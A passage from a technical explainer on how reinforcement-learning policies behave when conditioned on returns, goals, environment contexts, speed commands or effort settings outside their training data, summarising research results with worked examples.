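The problem arises because some actions have more variable returns than others, not from randomness alone. If both actions had a standard deviation of 15, A's share would rise from 66% at a request of 60 to 75% at 70, because the better action would also be more likely to produce a high return. In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) prove a similar result for returns that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. If the spread σ is the same everywhere, any request above the relevant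 averages multiplies an action's original probability by exp(advantage/σ), where the advantage is how far the action's average return exceeds the average for that situation. They call the assumption impractical for real applications.

### A guarantee for predictable environments

How much randomness can return conditioning tolerate? Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a bound for policies trained on unlimited data. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step, episodes of H steps, and three conditions:

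- **Coverage.** From every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the data policy's runs earn the requested return.
- **Near-determinism.** Each action has a usual reward and a usual next situation, and the chance that either turns out differently is at most ε.
- **Consistency.** After each reward, the target falls by exactly that reward.

Under these conditions,

average requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

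The 1/α appears because a rare return is more likely to come from a rare event. If surprises affect 1% of runs and half of all runs earn the requested return, at most 2% of those runs can involve a surprise. If only 1% of runs earn it, all of those runs might involve a surprise.

To apply the bound to the gamble, we divide its payoffs by 100. The gamble has one step, and B departs from its usual result 1% of the time, so H = 1 and ε = 0.01. For a request of 10, α is 0.5, and the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 4 points on the original scale. The actual shortfall is zero. For a request of 100, α is 0.005 and the bound is 202 points, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall cannot exceed 100. The actual shortfall is 99.

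If ε stays fixed while coverage goes to zero, the bound grows without limit. With ε = 0.01 and one step, the bound is 12 points at 10% coverage, 102 at 1% and 1,002 at 0.1%. Longer episodes weaken the bound further, because it grows with H² while the largest possible return grows only with H.

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero, so the policy achieves any requested return that has positive coverage. If the user also requests the best possible return from each starting situation, the policy is optimal. Most of the standard tests in the previous section, such as simulated walking and Atari games, are deterministic or close to it, so they tend to hide the problem of luck.

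Choosing a lower target solves the problem in the gamble, but not in every case. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the only possible returns are 0 and 1. If ε is 0.01, the good action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the data, while the bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successful runs. A policy asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, whereas always choosing the good action would succeed 99% of the time. Lowering the target doesn't help here because the only other target is 0.

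Coverage can also be a problem in deterministic tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one with episodes of length H, where only target returns above H/2 favour the better first action. The data policy earns such a return with probability at most 10^(−H/2), which for a 20-step episode is at most one run in ten billion. A value-based method can avoid this problem because it needs examples of the individual steps, not of a whole run in which they all go well.

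### Good steps that never occurred in the same run

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, give a smaller deterministic example. An episode has two steps. At each step, the worse action earns 0 and the better one earns 1, so the best possible return is 2. The log contains two runs:

1. The worse action, then the better one, for a return of 1.
2. The better action, then the worse one, for a return of 1.

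The log includes every action at every step, so a person could easily see that the better action is worth taking twice. Combining parts of different runs this way is called stitching.

If the requested return is 2, the policy's behaviour depends on how it generalises, because no run has that label. Zhou and colleagues assume that it responds to an unseen target with a mixture of its responses to the targets recorded in the same situation. At the first step the only recorded target is 1, which appears once with each action, so the policy would choose the worse action half the time.

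Suppose the policy's only inputs are the current situation and target. If it starts with the better action, its remaining target is 1, which the log pairs with the better action at the second step, and it earns 2. If it starts with the worse action, its remaining target is still 2, which is again unseen. An even mixture would then earn 0.5 on average. Overall the policy averages 1.25, more than either logged run but well below 2.

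The assumption about mixtures is reasonable at the first step, because both actions have the same label and the network has no trend to continue instead. Zhou and colleagues prove a stronger result for policies that use only the current situation and target. They construct two environments that reward different actions but produce the same set of situations, returns-to-go and actions. Given the best return as its target, any such policy falls short of it by at least half a point in one of the two environments.

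They also tested stitching in a maze. Half the logged runs reached the goal by a detour, and the other half followed the start of the direct route but never reached the goal. The best logged return was 71.8. Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, and imitating the best 10% of runs gave 54.0. Value-based methods were also unreliable here, and CQL averaged 34.8.

Zhou and colleagues' own method averaged 91.5. It learns a simulator from the log, generates new runs by imitating the data policy in that simulator, and keeps the runs whose predicted return exceeds the best return in the log. A return-conditioned policy then trains on these runs, which brings high requests within its training range. The method depends heavily on the simulator. On a task where a robot arm moves an object into a tray, it succeeded 48% of the time with a transformer as the simulator and never with a simpler network.

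*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* drops the consistency condition instead. At every step, its method sets the target to the highest return-to-go recorded from the current situation, much as *Reinformer* does. In the two-step example, this ensures the better action at the second step but doesn't help with the first, where both actions have the same label. In a deterministic environment, the resulting policy is at least as good as one that follows the target of any single recorded run. However, a fix for stitching can make the policy more vulnerable to luck. In the gamble, the highest recorded return is 100, so the same rule would choose B.

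### Whether asking for more can deliver less

Yan and colleagues use the bound above to argue that the achieved return falls as the requested return rises. They start from the fact that very high returns must be rare. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of runs whose return exceeds the average by c or more is at most the variance of the returns divided by c².

For example, suppose the data policy's average return is 20 with a standard deviation of 10. At most 1/4 of its runs can reach 40, 1/16 can reach 60 and 1/64 can reach 100. For these requests, 1/α is therefore at least 4, 16 and 64. Yan and colleagues show that once the request is at or above the best recorded return, 1/α grows at least as fast as the square of the request for discrete returns. For continuous returns, it grows at least as fast as the request to the power 1.5 if the distribution is smooth enough. Both results hold with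 high probability, given a prior assumption about how likely unrecorded high returns are.

Rearranging the bound shows that the achieved return is at least the request minus ε(1/α + 2)H². With 100 steps and ε = 0.0002, εH² is 2, and this guaranteed minimum falls as the request rises. It is at most 28 for a request of 40, 24 for a request of 60, and −32 for a request of 100.

But a weaker guarantee doesn't mean the return has to fall, although the gamble shows that it can. The bound is an upper limit on the gap, and it is tight only in the sense that some environments have a gap of about that size. Its tightness therefore doesn't support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the achieved return must fall. A policy that levels off at 60 for every higher request, as Decision Transformer often roughly does, also satisfies the bound.

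Their experiments address a different problem, in policies that keep learning from new runs collected by requesting an expert's return. If the policy responds badly to that request, the new runs contain little information about how to do better. A Decision Transformer trained this way, starting from a log of random HalfCheetah actions, finished with a score of 2.2. Adding a critic's estimate of how to improve each action raised the final score to 59.4. Gradually increasing the requested return did not solve the problem.

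### Conditioning on averages instead of single outcomes

One remedy for luck in individual runs is to replace each run's return with the average return of runs that behaved the same way. In the gamble, every A run would be labeled 10 and every B run would be labeled 1. A request for 10 would then select A, and a request for 100 would be outside the training range, where developers at least know to be careful.

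Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proved when a target is safe to use. With unlimited data, a policy of this kind can reliably reach a target if and only if

P(next situation | history) = P(next situation | history, target reached).

Knowing that a run reached the target must not change the odds of the chance events in it. The gamble does not meet this condition, because B pays out 1% of the time overall but 100% of the time among runs that earned 100.

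Their method, ESPER, has to find suitable groups of runs without being told which events were due to chance. It works in three stages:

1. A network assigns each run to a cluster. Training rewards it if the cluster helps a second network predict the run's actions, and penalises it if the cluster helps a third network predict what the environment does next.
2. ESPER estimates the average return of each cluster.
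3. A return-conditioned policy trains with these averages as its labels.

The first stage pushes the clusters to reflect how the agent behaved, while leaving out how lucky it was.

Paster and colleagues built three tasks with chance events to test this. In the first, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while one of two gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Requesting a return of 1 should lead a return-conditioned policy to take that gamble a third of the time, for an average return of −0.17. The second task is Connect Four against an opponent that 20% of the time will not play in the rightmost column. Part of the logged data comes from a player who always plays in that column and so sometimes wins by luck. The third is a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. The table shows the best average return after tuning the target, where 1 is the maximum.

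| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The size of the gap in Connect Four is uncertain, because Decision Transformer's average return in that game is at most 0.2 elsewhere in the paper. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 to five million steps did not improve Decision Transformer, which is the expected result if the label is misleading. ESPER got closer to its targets with more data, and users could set its success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

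Paster and colleagues designed these small tasks to expose the problem, and they ran only three seeds. They also warn that ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment and that its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Averaging doesn't solve stitching either. Nothing is random in Zhou and colleagues' two-run example, and both runs would keep the label 1 however ESPER grouped them.

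In a game, luck can also come from the opponent, because a high return may only mean that the opponent played badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses an earlier method that labels each action with its return against the worst-case opponent. That label is accurate only if the game has no other randomness.

Some recent robot policies replace the return with a judgement about each action. In RECAP, which *ExToken* (2026) summarises, developers train a value function to estimate each action's advantage. The robot model in *π∗0.6* (2025) then receives a two-valued input showing whether the advantage is above a threshold. In the gamble, A has an advantage of 4.5 and B has an advantage of −4.5, so asking for a good action selects A. This works only if the value function averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes. Users also can't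 ask for an extreme return, because the input has no setting above "good".

### Success conditioning as a cautious improvement

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks how much conditioning improves on the data policy, instead of whether it finds the best one. Success conditioning means collecting runs, keeping those that succeeded, and imitating their actions. Fine-tuning a language model on its own correct answers is an example. If Q(s, a) is the chance of success after action a, and V(s) is the overall chance of success in situation s, the new policy is

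π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s).

This is the same Bayes formula, with success in place of a particular return. Russo proves that this policy never has a lower success rate than the data policy. It is the exact solution to a problem that maximises an estimate of the improvement while limiting how far the policy moves from the data. In every situation, three quantities are equal:

- the relative gain in the chance of success from using the new policy for one step
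- the size of the change in the policy, measured by the average of (π₊/β − 1)² over the data policy's actions
- the squared ratio of the standard deviation of Q to its mean, across the data policy's actions

Conditioning on success hardly changes the policy if the actions have similar success rates. Suppose two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the data policy uses them equally. The conditioned policy chooses them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%, so conditioning closes only 1% of the gap. Developers can detect this failure without new runs by measuring how much conditioning changes the policy.

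In the earlier example with a rarely used good action, the data policy succeeded about 2% of the time and the conditioned policy 50%. A 50% success rate is far below the 99% that was possible, but it is a 25-fold improvement in one round.

The claim that conditioning never does harm is about the chance of success, defined in the gamble as earning 100. The data policy succeeds 0.5% of the time and the conditioned policy succeeds 1% of the time, so conditioning doubles the chance of success, as the theory predicts. But the average return falls from 5.5 to 1, because earning 100 is a poor substitute for a high average return.

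Russo shows how to define success so that improving the success rate also improves the average return. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each run counts as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The table applies this definition and two others to the gamble.

| Definition of success | Chance of choosing A | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None (the data policy) | 50% | 5.5 |
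| Random, with probability equal to return/100 | 91% | 9.2 |
| Return above 5 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Return of 100 | 0% | 1.0 |

The moderate threshold works better than the definition that matches the average because it separates the two actions more sharply. Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions. One reliably returned about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 but often returned close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold improved the policy up to a point. Beyond that, the policy began to favour the volatile actions and did worse than the data policy.

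Measuring the change in the policy doesn't detect this second failure. In the last row the policy has changed a great deal, which correctly indicates a large gain in the chance of earning 100 but gives no information about the average return. Russo's guarantee also covers only exact conditioning on successes that occur in the data. It doesn't cover a network's response to a return absent from the data, or most errors caused by limited data.

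### When each account applies

Luck matters most when some actions have more variable returns than others and the requested return is near the top of the recorded range. In a deterministic task, the more likely problem is that no recorded run combines the right steps. Text generation is deterministic in this sense because choosing a word just adds it to the text, although a randomly varying grade could reintroduce luck. Russo's account applies when success is a fair measure of what the developer wants and occurs often enough to learn from.

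Return conditioning doesn't always fail in a random environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* includes a simulation of a shop pricing perishable stock over 20 periods with random demand. The training data came from a fairly good pricing rule, and the target return was close to the best achievable average. RvS reached 97.0% of the optimal return and Decision Transformer 96.3%, while plain imitation reached 96.8%. Conditioning made little difference, as Russo's analysis would suggest when the policy that generated the data is already good.

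When the log came from nearly random prices, both return-conditioned policies fell to about 86%, while plain imitation stayed at 95% or more. High returns in that log were presumably rarer and depended more on lucky demand. The survey attributes the drop to a lack of data near the requested return, and the simulation can't separate that explanation from luck.

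## Goals and environment parameters that were not in training

Besides a target score, a policy can receive a goal, such as a position for a robot's hand, a place for a box or an arrangement of several cubes. Unlike scores, goals can lie in different directions, and one can lie on the way to another. A network that learns these relations may be able to reach goals it has never trained on.

### Relabelling reached states as goals

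Goal relabelling is hindsight labelling applied to goals. For each recorded step, the program picks a later situation from the same run and stores it, or only the relevant part of it, as the goal. If a robot is pushing a box across a table, for example, the goal can be the box's later position. The program then recomputes the reward, which is usually 1 if the box is close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise. A run of 50 steps can give more than 1,200 situation-goal pairs.

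Relabelling also determines the training range. If no run moved the box to the left half of the table, no relabelled goal is there, whatever the robot was trying to do. The range of situation-goal pairs is narrower still, because each goal is paired only with earlier situations from its own run. If one run goes from A to B and another from B to C, the policy never trains on going from A to C. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) defines a test of this kind of generalisation, using goals that can be reached only by combining the behaviour of several data-collecting policies.

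Goals that were not in training can still be an easy test. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of training with goals on the black squares of a chessboard and testing with goals on the white squares, which only requires interpolation. For a harder test, the paper puts training goals near the centre of the map and test goals near the edge.

### Goals on the untrained side of the table

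Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, first studied a point that moves on a plane by at most one unit per step in each dimension. The training data lay mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lay all around that circle and around another of radius 20. The best rule is to move in the direction g − s, where s is the current position and g is the goal. A policy that learns this rule can reach any goal.

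Plain imitation generalised well from clean expert runs but copied the errors in noisy ones. CQL, the pessimistic value-based method from the earlier comparisons, lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. With clean expert data it stayed in the upper half of the plane, and it generalised fairly well only when the data were plentiful and varied. Weighted imitation was the most consistent method. It copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than usual.

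Yang and colleagues then built a benchmark of 26 tasks for a simulated robot arm or hand, in nine groups. Each group has one task inside the training range, and the other 17 tasks have an untrained starting region, goal region or both. In one pushing group, for example, the box started and ended on the right in training. The group's three out-of-range tasks are pushing the box from right to left, from left to right, and between two places on the left. The table shows average success over 200 goals per task and five seeds, in percent.

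| Method | Approach | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT, best version | Weighted imitation | 91.2 | 70.9 |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation | 83.3 | 40.5 |
| CQL | Pessimistic values | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| MSG | Pessimistic values | 68.5 | 43.1 |
| GCSL | Imitation with relabelling | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| DDPG | Ordinary values | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Plain imitation | Imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 |

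Yang and colleagues conclude that weighted imitation generalises better than pessimistic value learning. The averages only partly support this. GoFAR did worse on unfamiliar goals than both pessimistic methods, and CQL kept 68% of its in-range success, close to WGCSL's 70%. Much of the gap between CQL and WGCSL already existed on familiar goals, because CQL could barely slide objects or control the hand.

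Lifting an object is a fairer comparison, because the leading methods all reached nearly all of the low goals used in training. CQL reached 100% of the low goals and 44.6% of the high ones, compared with 98.6% and 66.6% for WGCSL and 99.3% and 78.3% for the best version of GOAT. CQL's pessimism does seem to have hurt generalisation here. Plain imitation fell from 72.4% on the low goals to 3.0% on the high ones.

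### What the theory covers and what GOAT adds

To explain which techniques should help, Yang and colleagues proved that a policy's shortfall from an expert is, with high probability, at most

2R_max / (1 − γ)² · (imitation error + expert gap + distribution shift + sampling error).

Here R_max is the largest reward, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The expert gap is the difference between the true expert and the weighted data that the policy imitates. Distribution shift measures how much the pairs of situations and goals in testing differ from those in training. Sampling error shrinks as the number of examples grows, which is the paper's argument for relabelling.

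For goals in a completely untrained region, this bound guarantees nothing. The distribution shift is then 2, its largest possible value, so the bound is at least 4R_max/(1 − γ)². With rewards between 0 and R_max, no policy can fall short by more than R_max/(1 − γ), which is smaller. Giving more weight to rare examples can't fix this, because it adds no examples of untrained goals. The theory is a reasonable guide to what to improve in training, but success on the left of the table depends on whether the network has learned something like "move along g − s".

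GOAT, their own method, multiplies the imitation loss for each example by

w = u(s, g) · exp(β A(s, a, g)) · 1[A(s, a, g) ≥ c].

Here A is the recorded action's advantage, and β sets how strongly it counts. The last factor discards examples with an advantage below c. This helps when the data contain several ways of reaching a goal, since blending two good routes may produce a bad one. The factor u depends on an ensemble, a group of value networks with different random starting weights. If their estimates for a pair differ, similar data are probably scarce, so the pair gets a higher weight. In practice this favoured examples whose goals were farther away.

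The best version of GOAT also trains its value networks with expectile regression, the asymmetric loss that *Reinformer* uses to predict high returns. GOAT reverses the asymmetry, penalizing overestimates more than underestimates.

Adding the parts one at a time raised success on the out-of-range tasks as follows:

| Method so far | Out-of-range success (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 21.7 |
| + relabelling | 28.8 |
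| + advantage weighting | 53.1 |
| + discarding poor examples, and the ensemble | 63.4 |
| + uncertainty weight u | 67.9 |
| + expectile regression | 70.9 |

Advantage weighting added 24.3 points, while the uncertainty weight, the part aimed most directly at unfamiliar goals, added 4.5. Most of the improvement came from choosing better actions to imitate. The parts might have contributed different amounts if they had been added in another order.

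The same shift was much harder in some tasks than in others. When goals moved from the right side to the left, the best version of GOAT succeeded 99.9% of the time at moving the arm to a point, 87.9% at picking up and placing an object, 75.6% at pushing and 45.1% at sliding. Sliding requires the robot to judge how far an object will travel after it lets go, so a small error in the action matters more.

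Developers who know a symmetry of the task can build it into the network. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for rotation, so that rotating the scene rotates the action too. When both were trained only on goals in one quadrant of the workspace, this network did better across the whole workspace than an ordinary one, though both did worse than when trained on goals from the whole workspace.

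### Nearby goals and distant ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study when a policy trained on nearby goals can reach distant ones, where distance is roughly how long the best route takes. For example, a policy may have trained in every room of a building but never on a route across it.

Their condition is planning invariance. If w is a waypoint on a best route from s to g, the policy must act the same way whether it receives the final goal or the waypoint:

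π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

Suppose such a policy acts optimally for every goal less than 10 steps away, from every starting point. If a goal is 16 steps away, a waypoint lies about 8 steps along a best route to it. The policy takes the same action for the goal as it would for the waypoint, and that action is optimal. It can repeat this after every step until it reaches the goal. The same argument extends the policy's range from 10 steps to 20, then to 40, and so on.

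One way to get this property is to learn a distance d and always choose the action that brings the goal closest. The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

but it need not be the same in both directions, since climbing a hill can take longer than coming down. Some network architectures satisfy the inequality whatever their weights are.

Real policies make errors, so Myers and colleagues use a factor η for the fraction of the success rate that remains each time the distance to the goal doubles. A policy that always succeeds at 10 metres succeeds 51% of the time at 80 metres if η = 0.8, and 12.5% of the time if η = 0.5. They treat 0.5 as a critical value because the success rates summed over all distances are then infinite. Distant goals can still be unreliable above this value, since at η = 0.6 the success rate after ten doublings is only 0.6%.

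In a simple navigation task, a method built around the triangle inequality had an η of about 0.8, while several methods that used an ordinary distance between learned vectors had an η near 0.5. The methods that waypoints helped least also generalised best over distance, as the theory predicts. Myers and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away. Some methods kept part of their success at greater distances, but none generalised perfectly.

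Invariance alone is not enough for the proof, which also requires the policy to have mastered nearby goals everywhere. A policy that acts at random is perfectly invariant because it ignores the goal, but it performs poorly even on nearby goals. The proof covers only new pairings of places reached in training, so it does not apply to the left half of a table if no training run went there.

### When training on distant goals makes nearby ones harder

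Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that including distant goals in training can make a policy worse at nearby ones. They varied how far ahead they picked goals when relabelling the training data. At test time, a perfect planner split each task into nearby subgoals, spaced at the same distance for every policy. Imitation policies trained on more distant goals did much worse. Policies trained by reinforcement learning also got worse, but usually by less.

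The reason is that a distant goal contains less information about the next action. Suppose a robot has to move three cubes, and all six possible orders are equally common in the data. The arrangement after the first move shows which cube the robot moved first, so it provides log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The final arrangement is the same for every order, so it provides none. A policy that trains mostly on final arrangements can reduce its loss by relying on the current situation and largely ignoring the goal.

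Zhou and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about the data, this information cannot increase as the goal gets farther away in time. They also measured how much small changes in the goal changed the policies' actions. Training with longer horizons made the policies less sensitive to the goal relative to the current situation, even for nearby goals.

To restore it, they trained a policy for distant goals to react to changes in the situation as a policy trained only on nearby goals does. Success on the three-cube tasks rose from 4% to 30%, and from 18% to 74% when only one of the three cubes had to move. The method needs considerably more computation. A simpler precaution is to sample mostly nearby goals and only a few distant ones, which often preserved good performance.

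The nearby goals in this experiment were well inside the training range, so a check based on distance from that range would not have flagged them.

### Telling a policy about its environment

Some control inputs describe the world instead of what the user wants, such as the mass of a robot's load or the friction of the floor. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) describes this field as contextual reinforcement learning. The possible states and actions stay the same, but the effects of actions, the rewards or the starting states depend on a context c.

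Developers often train one policy across many contexts without giving it the context as an input, a practice known as domain randomisation. This works if one behaviour is good enough in every context. Biedenkapp gives an example where it can't work: the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only if they differ. If both contexts are equally likely, a policy without the context as an input gets an average reward of 0.5 whatever it does, while a policy with it can always get 1.

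Researchers usually give a policy the context by appending it to the other inputs. Biedenkapp warns that this doesn't always help and may require very different training settings. The policy also needs training data in which the context varies, and building many versions of a robot or its environment can be expensive.

### A straight-line approximation around one context

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train in a single context, c₀, and use known equations to estimate what would have happened in others. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

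Q(s, a, c) = average of [r + γ Q(s′, a′, c)].

Here s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Their context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces the true outcome in context c with a linear estimate. For an environment without randomness, the estimate is

s′(c) ≈ s′(c₀) + (ds′/dc) · (c − c₀),
r(c) ≈ r(c₀) + (dr/dc) · (c − c₀).

The derivative of the reward includes the effect of the change in the next state. If the robot trained with a 1 kg load, the program can turn each recorded step into an estimated step with a 1.1 kg load. The policy also trains on these estimated steps, which widens the range of loads it trains on without new runs.

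Chapman and colleagues proved that if the environment and policy are smooth and the discount factor is small enough, the error in Q is at most a constant times (c − c₀)², where c₀ is the training context and c is the new one. In a small grid world where the context was the chance of slipping, they calculated the error exactly and found that near the training context it grew with the square of the distance.

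The approximation fails where the true relationship curves too much. For example, a force of 1 gives a mass m an acceleration of 1/m, and the linear estimate around m = 1 is 2 − m. At m = 1.1, the estimate is 0.90 instead of 0.91. At m = 2, it is 0 instead of 0.5, and at m = 3 it is −1, which would mean the object accelerates against the force. The method also can't handle a sudden change, such as a foot losing contact with the ground, because there is no derivative at that point.

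Chapman and colleagues compared their method, which trains on estimates of nearby contexts, with domain randomisation over real nearby contexts and with a baseline trained only at c₀, the training context. On a pendulum with varying gravity and target position, both their method and domain randomisation consistently beat the baseline. On a simulated cheetah with a commanded speed, both did nearly as well at speeds from 0 to 2 as in the training context, while the baseline began to get worse. Above 2.6, the baseline did best.

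### Reversed controls

A small change in the environment can sometimes require the opposite action. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, compare this to using a colleague's laptop and finding that the trackpad scrolls the other way. They built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark to test such changes. In some tasks a context variable reverses the effect of every motor command, and in others it swaps two controls. Other tasks have continuous parameters, and the required direction of action differs between regions of the parameter space, so two nearby settings in different regions can need opposite actions.

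Interpolation is harmful when two settings require opposite actions. Suppose the right action is −2x with normal controls and +2x with reversed ones, where x is the distance from the target. Averaging the two gives an action of 0, which does nothing in either case.

The benchmark separates tasks where one behaviour can do well in every context from tasks where no single behaviour can, unless the policy has a memory. Each policy was trained on 20 contexts and tested on 20 new ones inside the training range and 20 outside it. The table shows average scores over all three sets, on a scale from about 0 to 1, where higher is better.

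| Policy | How it gets the context | One behaviour can work | Behaviours conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | It doesn't | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Context appended to input | Given | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | Given | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DMA*-SH | Inferred from recent steps | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Giving the policy the context made little difference when one behaviour could work across contexts, but a large difference when different contexts needed conflicting behaviours. In a simple task with varying mass and friction, domain randomisation scored 69 and a policy with the context appended scored 65. When a reversed control replaced friction, domain randomisation scored 16 and the policy with the context scored 72.

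The last two policies in the table use a hypernetwork, a network that produces some of the weights of another network. A context that can change the weights can directly flip the sign of the policy's response, whereas a policy that receives the context as one more input has to learn to do this indirectly. DMA*-SH, the method of Benad and colleagues, also learns to predict what the environment will do next and uses the same generated weights for prediction and control. It does better than the simpler policies, but this gain is much smaller than the gain from having the context at all.

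The controls are either normal or reversed, so the test contexts differ from the trained ones mainly in the other parameter, such as mass. The benchmark tests whether a policy can choose between two known behaviours at an unfamiliar mass. It doesn't show whether a policy trained only with normal controls could work out the reversed behaviour.

### Speed commands for walking robots

Commanded speed is one of the few controls that researchers have pushed past its trained range on real or realistically simulated machines. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), a legged robot trained with forward speed commands between −1 and 1 m/s. When commanded to move forward at 1.23 m/s without moving sideways or turning, it reliably reached 1.2 m/s.

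*PACE* (2026) used the same training range but commanded 2 m/s. The baseline policy fell repeatedly at first. Adding a correction for estimated disturbances improved its tracking, so the baseline's failure wasn't entirely due to the robot's physical limits. The two results come from different robots and controllers, so they can't show where between 1.23 and 2 m/s a policy starts to fail.

The form of the command also affects how well a policy generalizes. *Contact-conditioned learning of multi-gait locomotion policies* (2024) tested policies for simulated four-legged robots on a grid of speeds inside and outside the training range. The policies did about equally well inside the range, but one whose commands described the robot's contacts with the ground did best outside it.

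A policy can also perform poorly at speeds within the training range. *Walk Like Dogs* (2025) tested a motion generator that learned from recordings of dogs, with forward speeds from 0.6 to 2.4 m/s. It generally followed commands well but did worse at a fast gallop, where data were sparse, and around the change from pacing to trotting. At a change of gait, as at the boundary between normal and reversed controls, a small change in the command requires a different pattern of movement.

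### Choosing a better measure of distance

Distance from the training range is most informative when one policy does one task and the right action changes smoothly with the control. For example, the error bound of the linear approximation grows with the square of the distance. Distance is a poor guide for comparing settings on either side of a sudden change, or for comparing different tasks, as the results for reaching and sliding show. It also doesn't show whether a policy has learned to ignore its goal.

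*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that finds a training example similar to the new request, called an anchor, and works from the difference between the two. Suppose the trained goals run from 0 to 10 and a user asks for 12. The policy can treat this as the goal 8 plus a difference of 4. This combination is new, but the policy has trained on the goal 8 and on many pairs of goals that differ by 4. A request for 25 would still be a problem, because it is 15 away from even the closest trained goal, and no two trained goals differ by more than 10.

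The policy handles these combinations by modeling the interaction between the anchor and the difference as a sum of a few products. It also uses pretrained image features and learns which anchors to choose. In simulated robot tasks with unseen goals, it succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 30% for a standard goal-conditioned policy. On two real-robot tasks, the success rates were 50% and 18%.

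Jung and colleagues also tested whether developers could predict errors on unseen goals before running the robot. A lower error on held-out data from the training range usually meant a lower error outside it for their own policy, but not consistently for the standard policy. Requests whose differences were rare in training also had larger errors, so measuring this rarity can help identify risky goals. They tested both predictions against the policy's errors on expert recordings, not its success at completing tasks.

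Success on goals inside the training range was an even weaker guide to success on unseen goals. All the versions succeeded on 94% to 99% of goals inside that range. On unseen goals, replacing a simple network with a transformer lowered the standard policy's success rate from 30% to 20% but raised that of the paper's own policy from 59% to 69%.

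## Language models with an adjustable setting: effort, length and preference weights

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning usually improves the answer but costs more to run, so developers let users choose how much the model reasons. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek launched in September 2026, takes an effort number from 1 to 100. The number goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, with a note that a higher number is a request for more thorough reasoning.

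### How DeepSeek trains an effort number

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how the model learns effort control through reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes several responses at each of a limited set of effort levels. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for that question and level, and less likely if it is below. A long response at high effort is therefore never compared directly with a short one at low effort.

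The levels come to differ because the reward includes a length penalty that depends on the effort number b:

penalty = min{C_max, k(b) · ℓ / L_norm}, with k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min)/τ).

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length, and C_max caps the penalty. The coefficient k(b) starts at k₀ for the lowest trained level, b_min, and shrinks as effort rises. The constant τ controls how quickly it shrinks, and DeepSeek sets τ to a multiple of the average gap between trained levels.

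For example, suppose k₀ = 0.5, b_min = 25, τ = 25, L_norm = 10,000 and C_max = 1, and a correct answer earns 1 point. At effort 25, k is 0.5, so a response with 8,000 reasoning tokens loses 0.4 points. At effort 75, k is 0.5 · e⁻² ≈ 0.068, and the same response loses 0.054 points. Another 4,000 tokens are worthwhile at effort 25 only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. At effort 75, the threshold is 2.7 percentage points.

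DeepSeek chose an exponential because extra reasoning has diminishing returns. Suppose the benefit of one more token falls with length as a · exp(−ℓ/s), for constants a and s. The best length is where this benefit equals the penalty per token, k(b)/L_norm. Solving for ℓ gives

best length = constant + (s/τ) · (b − b_min),

so the best length rises in a straight line with the effort number. With s = 5,000 and τ = 25, every ten points of effort would add 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek presents this as a rough motivation and doesn't claim that measured lengths must follow the line. The formula also stops applying once the penalty reaches its cap, because further tokens are then free.

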